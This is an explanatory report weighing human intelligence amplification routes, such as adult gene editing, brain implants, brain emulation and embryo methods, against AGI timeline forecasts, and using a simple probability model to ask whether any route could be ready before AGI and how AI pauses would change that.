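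A commenter who manages an immune-cell engineering lab considered delivery the hardest step. Even in a dish, with chemicals that nobody could use in a living brain, it is hard to get genes into more than 70% of some cell types. The commenter thought the technology would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. One of the proposers replied that companies were already working on delivery to treat single-gene brain diseases, and that one product had reached 5% to 20% of brain cells in non-human primates. In mice, a virus had delivered an editor that made one intended change in about 60% of neurons.

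The plan needs far more than one edit. The most simultaneous edits that GeneSmith and kman found reported in a human cell were 31 with base editors and three with prime editors, in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. A doctoral student had made several thousand edits in one cell, but only by targeting a gene that has thousands of copies. Several rounds of treatment could produce more edits if the immune system tolerated them.

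#### Would the edits do anything?

Genetic studies measure the effect of carrying a variant from conception. Some of the relevant genes act mostly before birth. DCX, for example, is active in young neurons as they move into place, and its activity falls about 80-fold between the second trimester and age 27, so changing its regulation in an adult would probably achieve little. Other genes, including groups involved in synapses and the insulation of nerve fibres, stay active throughout adulthood. GeneSmith and kman assumed that an average variant would have half as much effect in an adult as in an embryo.

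They also assumed that half the intended edits would succeed in an average cell, that editors could reach 90% of variants, that 98% of variants lay outside protein-coding DNA and were therefore safer to edit, and that errors would cost 5% of the benefit. The share of an embryo's gain that an adult would get is then

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.21$$

With the genetic data available in 2023, from about 135,000 people, they calculated that editing an embryo could add at most about 30 IQ points, and that an adult would therefore gain about 6. In their model, data from three million people and 2,500 edits would raise the adult gain to over 100 points, far above Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 points).

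The large figure depends on edits nobody can yet make. GeneSmith and kman estimate that the average variant has an effect of 0.2 points, so 31 edits, after the same discount, would add about 1.3 points. The figure also depends on the guess that adults keep half the effect. One reviewer of the proposal thought development so important that adults might keep only 1% to 20% of it, which would reduce 100 points to between 2 and 40.

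Several critics with relevant training were more negative. A stem-cell biologist called delivery to adult brains "doomed" and said that anyone who wanted a large gain should change how the brain develops. Another commenter compared genes to the few lines of code that set up an artificial neural network. The commenter argued that changing the code after training does not retrain the network, and that an adult brain has finished most of its training. A molecular geneticist rejected this comparison because adult brains still change, but thought that reliable editing at this scale would take several breakthroughs.

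A more technical objection is that thousands of variants may act on a much smaller number of underlying quantities, such as how readily synapses change. People with more of the favourable variants would then be closer to the best level of each quantity, but changing all the variants at once could go well past it. A model that adds up the variants' separate effects would predict a gain even if the person got worse. GeneSmith and kman accept that their additive model must fail eventually, but expect it to hold somewhat beyond the present human range.

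Safety is also uncertain. Different cells would receive different sets of edits, and some edits would land in the wrong place. The proposers point out that an average neuron has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and usually still works. This is only mildly reassuring, because the edits would cluster in DNA that matters for brain function. A computational cognitive neuroscientist predicted that any substantial gain would come with severe mental illness.

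GeneSmith and kman put the chance of having something ready for human testing within five years at 10%. The laboratory manager thought it would take 10 to 20 years, and at least $5 million to $10 million, just to prove the concept in mice. The two estimates are compatible, since someone who expects a project to take 15 years might still see a 10% chance of finishing in five. GeneSmith has since started a company, opened a laboratory and begun experiments on cultured cells. Benson-Tilsen prefers embryo methods, giving them a full section in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* and other approaches only subsections. He concedes that embryo methods cannot help anyone already alive, but thinks they are quite likely to work.

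### Brain-computer interfaces

The corpus callosum, the main bridge between the brain's two hemispheres, contains about 200 million nerve fibres. The implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes (Blackwell, *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, 2026), or about one for every 195,000 of those fibres. In the first recipient, only 10% to 15% of the electrodes work, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

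Benson-Tilsen estimates in the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. A comment on Thiergart's *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023) cites a finding that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. At that rate, the years needed to go from $N_0$ to $N_1$ neurons are

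$$n = 7.4 \times \log_2 \frac{N_1}{N_0}$$

On this trend, going from 10,000 to a million takes 49 years, and starting from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes takes about 73. A single good design could beat the trend. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk promised an implant with three times the capability later that year. If he meant three times as many electrodes, that would equal about 12 years of progress at the trend's rate. But the trend counts only recording, and an implant that improved thinking would also have to write signals into the brain.

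Electrodes also kill neurons. The "butcher number" is how many neurons a device destroys for each one it records. It is about 200 for the Utah array, a long-established implant, and about 2.5 for the newer Neuropixels probe. Recording a million neurons would therefore destroy between 2.5 million and 200 million others. Even 200 million is only about 0.2% of the brain's neurons, but the damage would be concentrated in the areas the implant was supposed to improve. Ultrasound can measure activity with less damage, but its resolution is about a tenth of a millimetre. A cube that wide contains about 16 neurons at the density of the human cortex sample that researchers have mapped.

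#### Better communication without better reasoning

The best recent results are impressive as medicine. By late January 2026 Neuralink had 21 trial participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications. Several of them controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who used another system to type 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong.

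Software has improved quickly too. In October 2026 Neuralink announced smoother cursor control after training its software on some of the 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, cut the share of words that end-to-end speech decoders got wrong from about 25% to 10%. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant, on a benchmark it designed itself.

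None of these results shows a gain in general cognition in healthy people. Neuralink's trials are for people who have lost movement or speech, and its best participants matched the speed of an able-bodied person using a mouse. Meta used a scanner outside the head to record brain activity in nine people who could type normally, but its software only worked out which sentences they were typing.

Faster communication with a computer may not help people think better. A faster keyboard wouldn't help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof, and Shulman likewise thought that thinking speed was a tighter limit than communication. Benson-Tilsen objects that programmers don't know what a computer should do with signals from the brain to help it think. The first Neuralink recipient could control a cursor with perhaps 100 to 150 working electrodes, so good cursor control is little evidence that an implant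 could carry anything as complex as a thought.

He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can already use signals from other neurons. An implant could add long-distance links within one brain. In support, he notes that the fibres connecting distant regions take up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. But larger brains generally need a greater share of wiring, so the difference may reflect size as much as intelligence.

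### Linked brains, drugs, stimulation and training

Linking two people's brains might need around 10,000 connections, about a hundredth of the number needed to rewire one brain and close to what implants may soon provide. Benson-Tilsen thinks this alone makes it worth trying. The partners could share ideas faster than they could speak, and perhaps share some that they could not put into words. But they would still be two people, and he is unsure that they would solve problems neither could solve alone, a gain nobody has measured.

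He also lists more speculative methods, such as transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, or using signalling molecules to restore adults' childhood capacity for learning. Researchers can't yet grow good enough neurons, and the adult brain may have permanently lost some of the connections that childhood learning depends on.

Drugs, stimulation and training are much easier to test. Stimulants tend to improve attention or memory slightly in healthy adults. People who practise working-memory tasks mostly get better at those tasks, with little benefit to general reasoning. Benson-Tilsen dismisses nearly all of these methods as "weaksauce", without giving effect sizes. He argues that a treatment such as magnetic stimulation might remove something that holds a person back, but that people already have days when nothing does, and those days set the limit on what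 they can solve. An advocate of biological methods other than gene editing concedes that nobody has robust estimates of how much these methods would raise IQ.

### Two attempts to estimate the timing

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to consider how neurotechnology might help with alignment. They sorted their ideas into six options:

- brain-computer interfaces that extract human knowledge and values for AI systems to learn from
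- neurotechnology that enhances people generally
- research into how people form values, so that developers can train AI in a similar way
- "cyborgism", which combines human and AI thinking
- whole brain emulation
- interfaces that turn people's reactions into a reward signal for AI.

Only general enhancement and emulation clearly fit a human-first route. Most of the others use brains to improve the training of an AI.

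Groups of participants rated the options on speed, feasibility and impact on alignment. They ranked the options from fastest to slowest without giving calendar dates, assuming that the neuroscience would go very well. The options they expected to help most were also the slowest and least feasible. The exception was cyborgism, which they considered slow and difficult but did not expect to help much. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers quickly ranked the options by cost themselves. This two-hour exercise is weak evidence, but it shows that even specialists interested in neurotechnology did not expect its most useful forms to come first.

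Foresight Institute's *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023* reports that Lisa Thiergart, who helped organise the workshop, later cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

In *We have to Upgrade* (March 2023), the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb estimated that it would take about 15 years to upgrade human minds, probably with brain-computer interfaces. He expected AGI in three or four years and a loss of human control two or three years after that. By his estimates, humans would lose control in about 2029 and the upgrade would arrive in about 2038. He attached "very big error bars" to the 15 years and did not explain how he had reached the figure.

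Commenters thought he was far too optimistic. One gave an upgrade within 15 years essentially no chance, because adapting and testing a method that already worked in chimpanzees could take that long, and no such method exists. The commenter could imagine an upgrade within 30 years given radical breakthroughs, but mostly in worlds where somebody had already built superintelligence. Another had begun a neuroscience doctorate hoping to enhance people within 15 to 30 years, then revised the estimate to 50 to 75, partly because academic biomedicine supports curing disease much more readily than improving healthy people.

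### An unknown lead time

The table converts these estimates into rough lead times for a treatment that eventually works. It allows eight years for human trials and two for retraining. It also adds five years of work on larger animals to the laboratory manager's estimate and assumes that interface trials can run while the number of connections grows.

| Basis | Research before human trials | Lead time if it works | First enhanced researchers |
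|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing, proposers' 10% case | 5 years | 15 years | 2041 |
| Gene editing, laboratory manager's estimate | 15 to 25 years | 25 to 35 years | 2051 to 2061 |
| Interface with a million connections, old trend | Overlaps with trials | 51 years | 2077 |

The important words are "if it works". A germline programme is bound to be slow because the children have to grow up. The lead time for adult gene editing could be 15 years, or there could be no amount of research that makes it work. Let $q$ be the probability that a method can work at all. The chance that it is in time is then

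$$q \times P(L + w < A \mid \text{it works})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a germline method has a 70% chance of working and takes 39 years, and that an adult method has a 10% chance of working. Suppose also that either group of researchers then needs 10 years to solve alignment. If AGI arrives in 30 years, the germline method would be too late, and the adult method would have to be ready within 20 years. If the adult method has a 30% chance of meeting that deadline, given that it works, its overall chance of success is 3%. If AGI arrives in 60 years, the germline method's chance rises to 70%, while the adult method's is at most 10%.

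An AGI deadline can therefore rule out a method that is certain to be slow, but not one that might be quick, even if it probably won't work. Experiments could do more to resolve the doubt about whether such a method works than a later AGI date would. GeneSmith and kman suggest editing adult cows, because geneticists already have good polygenic scores for milk production. If hundreds of edits didn't change an adult cow's milk production, there would be much less reason to expect them to improve an adult human's reasoning.

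## How far the verdicts depend on the AGI date

Most estimates of the lead times fall between 15 and 70 years. Whether that is too slow depends on how likely a person thinks it is that AGI will take even longer. A simple model of which will arrive first gives rough numbers, but they are only illustrative because nobody knows the true shape of the distribution.

### A race against a constant risk

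Suppose that AGI, as long as nobody has built it, is equally likely to arrive in any coming year. If $\lambda$ is the yearly rate and $M$ the median number of years until AGI, a route with lead time $L$ is ready first with probability

$$P = e^{-\lambda L} = 2^{-L/M}$$

A route that takes as long as the median has a 50% chance, and one that takes twice as long has a 25% chance.

In 2021 Soares gave AGI an 85% chance of arriving by 2070, which was 49 years away. Setting $e^{-49\lambda}$ equal to 0.15 gives a constant arrival rate of 3.9% a year and a median wait of about 18 years. A 10-year route arrives before AGI with probability 68%, a 25-year route with probability 38%, and a 50-year route with probability 14%. These are the probabilities that the new researchers exist before AGI arrives. If they also need ten years to solve alignment, each figure falls by about a third, and the 25-year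 route drops to 26%.

On the odds that MIRI's executive director had stated, a 25-year route probably would not arrive in time, but it was far from hopeless. Its chances also compare well with what he expected from AGI itself. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Soares's estimate of 95% that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive to deploy. If so, he thought it 95% likely that the dangerous ones would disempower humanity. Multiplying these figures by his 85% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 77% chance of catastrophe by that date, which seemed a bit low to him. Of the remaining 23 points, 15 come from AGI not arriving by then. If it did arrive by then, his figures leave only about a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

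He wrote that most of the chance of survival came from "we have more time than I expect". When Carlsmith asked him about AGI after 2070, he said he would give much better odds. Someone who puts most of their hope in AGI arriving late has some reason to prepare projects that would help only in that case.

Soares's 85% is the chance that building dangerous AI becomes possible and affordable, which might happen some time before anyone builds it. He didn't count brain emulations or genetically engineered people as AI, so his figure doesn't include the routes this report compares with AI.

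### Beliefs that would justify a firmer rejection

A probability of AGI by 2070 only loosely constrains the probabilities for earlier years. Suppose Soares had kept his 85% but given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first ten years, with a constant rate afterwards. The 25-year route's chance of finishing before AGI would fall from 38% to 31%. With a 70% chance in the first ten years, it would fall to 23%. It could not fall below 15%, the probability he left for AGI after 2070, so he would have had to raise the 85% to call the route hopeless on timing alone.

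By autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers expected AGI much sooner, and the median answer in their poll was nine years. If the annual chance of AGI is constant, that median gives a 25-year route a 15% chance of finishing before AGI and a 50-year route a 2% chance. The timeline argument against these routes was therefore much stronger when Yudkowsky ruled out genetically modified children in 2023 than when Soares gave his odds in 2021.

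Doubts about whether a route will work can lower its chance of success as much as an earlier AGI date. If a 25-year route has only a 30% chance of ever working, its chance of working before AGI is 11% on Soares's odds. Moving the AGI median from 18 years away to 8 would have the same effect.

A commenter on the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* had spent a few years researching enhancement before switching to AI alignment. The commenter thought germline engineering could do a lot over several generations, but rejected it because there was nowhere near enough time for even one. This argument requires a much higher probability of early AGI than Soares gave in 2021.

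### AGI forecasts in 2026

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit where former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads a team. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is much narrower than AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

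In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) again reported slightly shorter timelines. It also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts describe a world without a pause. As of early October, the AI Futures Project had not published another update.

Their preferred method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every $d$ months, the months needed to go from an uplift of $u_0$ to $u_1$ are

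$$n = d \times \log_2 \frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These put the automated coder 21 months away, in about spring 2028. Today's uplift is hard to measure, and he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 gives 44 months and a date in 2030, still decades before most human-first routes could be ready. The step from automated coding to AGI is weaker. If Benson-Tilsen is right that AI lacks several basic ideas, companies could automate all their programming and still have to find them.

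Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He lowered both figures from the model's output because it seemed too confident to him. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report a median date of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research and development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, its panel of AI experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, gave a median of 2047.

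The institute's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could be dangerous long before it met that standard, and the panel might take a while to agree that one had met it. On the other hand, the 2050 median excludes the 20% chance that the panel will not have agreed by 2100. Including that chance moves the median to the late 2050s.

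The panel may also be underestimating the speed of progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Other researchers doubt very short timelines. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Toby Ord of Oxford University said AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Benson-Tilsen's median date for AGI in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* was about 2075, 52 years after he gave it.

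The table applies the constant-rate model to these dates. AI Futures gives its AGI medians in charts, and five years is only a rough approximation of such forecasts.

| Median years until AGI | 10-year route | 25-year route | 50-year route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (short forecasts of 2026) | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 9 (MIRI's 2023 poll) | 46% | 15% | 2% |
| 18 (Soares's 2021 odds) | 68% | 38% | 14% |
| 24 (expert panel's 2050) | 75% | 49% | 24% |
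| 52 (Benson-Tilsen in 2023) | 88% | 72% | 51% |

A 25-year route has a 3% chance of finishing before AGI under the first row's forecast and a 49% chance under the expert panel's. Including the panel's 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century raises the 49% to about 59%.

The middle estimates are 38 years from 2026 for emulation and 39 for the stronger germline methods. Either has about a 0.5% chance of arriving before AGI if the median time to AGI is 5 years, and a 33% chance or slightly less if it is 24 years. Soares's odds give a chance of 22% or 23%. They can be applied from 2026 because a constant rate gives the same odds from any year in which AGI has not yet arrived. All these figures assume that the route works.

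A much earlier emulation date would change this. In the comments on TsviBT's overview, one commenter pointed out that Manifold bettors gave brain emulation a 48% chance by 2039. A 13-year route has a 60% chance on Soares's odds. Another commenter replied that the site's incentives favour short-term bets, so its prices are weak evidence about anything more than a year away.

#### Two people with the same median

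The median alone can mislead. Someone might put 80% on a fast path to AGI with a 4-year median and 20% on a slow path with the panel's 24-year median. Their overall median would be about 5 years, as in the first row of the table, but a 25-year route would have an 11% chance of finishing before AGI instead of 3%. Nearly all of that 11% comes from the slow path.

Forecasters often expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall over time if it has not yet arrived. Halstead's two figures imply that an automated coder, if it has not already arrived, is less likely to arrive in a given year of the early 2030s than in a given year before 2030. Demski likewise expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall after 2030. A constant rate leaves out this decline, so when the median AGI date is near, it underestimates the chance that slow routes finish before AGI.

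### What a full pause would add

Suppose a pause starts at once, stops all AI progress for $T$ years, and leaves work on the route alone. AGI can then beat the route only in the years the pause doesn't cover:

$$P = e^{-\lambda (L-T)} \quad \text{for } T < L$$

If a pause lasts at least as long as a route's lead time, the route's probability of finishing before AGI is 1. On Soares's odds, a 15-year pause raises that probability from 38% to 68% for the 25-year route and from 14% to 26% for the 50-year route. A 30-year pause raises it to 46% for the 50-year route and to 100% for the 25-year route, leaving the new researchers five years to work before the pause ends.

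A pause increases a route's chance of finishing before AGI by the largest factor for people with the shortest timelines. With a 5-year median, a 15-year pause raises the 25-year route's chance from 3% to 25%. This helps explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can expect AGI soon and still recommend enhancement. But even a 30-year pause would give the 50-year route only a 6% chance, because the remaining 20 years are four times the median. For anyone confident that AGI is close, a route is likely to finish first only if the pause covers almost the whole lead time.

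Finishing a route in year 35 instead of year 45, which has the same effect as a ten-year pause, raises its chance of arriving before AGI from 18% to 26% on Soares's odds, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% with a 5-year AGI median. Benson-Tilsen estimates that finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point. In this model, that corresponds to an AGI median of roughly seven years, if the enhanced people would certainly succeed. With a 15-year median, the gain would be about six points. His estimate is therefore modest for most people who expect AGI within 15 years, though not for those who expect it within five.

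### AI tools for biology

The model holds lead times fixed, but AI could shorten the research. If AI tools halved the research time and AGI came no sooner, emulation's middle estimate would fall from 38 years to 19, and the germline estimate from 39 years to 31.5. On Soares's odds, emulation's chance would rise from 23% to 48% and the germline chance from 22% to 30%.

The assumption that AGI would come no sooner is optimistic, because AI good enough to double the speed of biology might well double the speed of AI research too. Emulation's chance would then return to 23%, since work on emulation and work on AGI would have sped up equally. The germline chance would fall to 9%, because childhood would last as long as before and take up more of the shorter time until AGI. General progress in AI therefore lowers the chance that germline methods succeed in time, even when it helps geneticists.

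A pause could separate the two effects, because Scher and colleagues would still allow specialised AI. If that AI halved research times during a 15-year pause, the chances on Soares's odds would be 86% for emulation and 53% for germline enhancement, compared with about 40% each without it. The halving is an invented figure, and Schons doubts that AI will change the emulation dates much.

This gives some reason to delay a pause, so that better tools exist when it begins. But the chance that AGI arrives during a five-year delay is about 18% on Soares's odds, and 50% if the median estimate for AGI is five years away.

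### Leaky and late pauses

If AI research continues at a fraction of its normal speed during a pause, the effective pause shrinks by that fraction. A 15-year pause with research at a third of its normal speed counts as a 10-year pause, and raises the 25-year route's chance to 56% instead of 68%. The two-year delay that Yudkowsky mentioned in the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* would raise that chance only from 38% to 41%.

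Some proposals aim to slow AI development rather than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 relies on slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Ten years at half speed would count as a five-year pause and raise the 25-year route's chance of being ready in time to 46%. But if the plan kept to its schedule, superintelligence would arrive in 14 years, before any route with a longer lead time was ready, including adult gene editing in its optimistic 15-year case.

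The constant-rate model also fails to show how much is lost by starting a pause late, because it treats AGI as equally near however much progress AI has made. Suppose instead that AGI needs five more years of work at normal speed, and that work continues at a tenth of that speed during a 30-year pause. If the pause starts now, three years' worth of work gets done during it, so AGI arrives two years after it ends, in year 32. If the pause starts in four years, only one year's worth of work remains, which takes ten years at the slower speed, so AGI arrives in year 14. A 25-year route is in time in the first case and 11 years too late in the second.

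Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021 about keeping research secret. If a company stops publishing only in the last months, almost everything other developers need will already be public, and he thought one of them might then need only three more months.

An early partial success might make a pause last longer. tsvibt lists convincing nearly everyone not to build AGI for a century among the problems that nobody knows how to solve, and expects that solving it will take more brainpower. If so, a modest treatment for adults that arrived in 15 years could help preserve the pause that a slower, stronger route needs. But anyone who wanted to break the agreement to pause might also have cleverer people to help them.

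### Why a pause is not the same as a late AGI date

In the model, a pause and slow AI progress both give a route more time, but under slow progress AI developers keep working and can use whatever emulation researchers publish. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were remixing and mutating emulated brains instead of searching for new circuits from scratch.

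Suppose an emulation project takes 38 years, and neuromorphic spillover from its partial results doubles the yearly chance of AGI from the halfway point. On Soares's odds, the project's chance of finishing before AGI falls from 23% to 11%. With the panel's 24-year median, it falls from 33% to 19%. A later AGI date improves the project's odds, but the spillover still lowers them. If AGI is late because AI developers lack ideas that the brain could supply, the spillover may even be more valuable to them.

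A pause, unlike slow progress, can bar developers from using those results. Inspectors could allow scanning and modelling for an emulation while stopping anyone from training a new AI on the brain's learning rules, if they could tell the two apart. This protection would end with the pause. If a 30-year pause ended eight years before the emulation was ready, and the published results then doubled the rate of AGI, the emulation's chance of arriving before AGI would fall from 73% to 54%.

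The same difference applies to enhanced people who might join AI companies. If a pause still held when they grew up, their most dangerous work would be illegal. Without a pause, nothing would stop them from speeding up AGI as adults, however late it had been expected to arrive.

### Verdicts on each route

The last column of the table applies the reversal check, which tests whether a later AGI date alone would turn a rejection into support. The results are based on reasonable grounds for rejecting each route, which may not be the reasons any particular person gave.

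| Route | Arrives before AGI | Gain large enough | Humane values | Avoids hastening AGI | Rejection rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Late on most dates, and may never work | Yes, if copies run fast | Serious doubt | Serious doubt | Both |
| One round of embryo selection | About 21 to 26 years | No | Probably | Probably | Feasibility |
| Repeated selection or large-scale editing | About 28 to 56 years | Probably, for some children | Probably for small shifts, unknown at the extremes | Uncertain | Timelines |
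| Gene editing in adults | 15 to 35 years, if it works | Doubtful for most people | Uncertain | Probably | Feasibility |
| Interface with a million connections | About 51 years on the old trend | Unproven | Doubtful if linked to an untrusted AI | Some risk | Both |
| Linked brains | Possibly soon | Unmeasured | Uncertain | Some risk | Feasibility |

The verdict on the stronger germline methods depends most clearly on the AGI date. On the middle estimate, their chance of being ready in time is under 1% if the median AGI date is 5 years away and about 59% if it is 52 years away. Their remaining scientific problems also look easier to solve than those of the other strong routes. A later date would not necessarily persuade a critic who rejects these methods on safety grounds because they think enhanced theorists would speed up AGI more than alignment.

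A later AGI date would not change the verdict on emulation for anyone who takes spillover seriously, since AI developers would also have longer to use the results of emulation research. A well-enforced pause on AI development would answer both that objection and the objection that emulation would arrive too late. It would not settle whether a dead brain contains enough information, or whether the emulation would keep the original person's values.

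The probability that adult gene editing works at all limits how much extra time can help. If that probability is 10%, the overall chance of success can't exceed 10%, even with a median AGI date 50 years away or a 30-year pause. Extra years would still let researchers try other methods, and a good result in animals could raise the limit well before the AGI date became clear.
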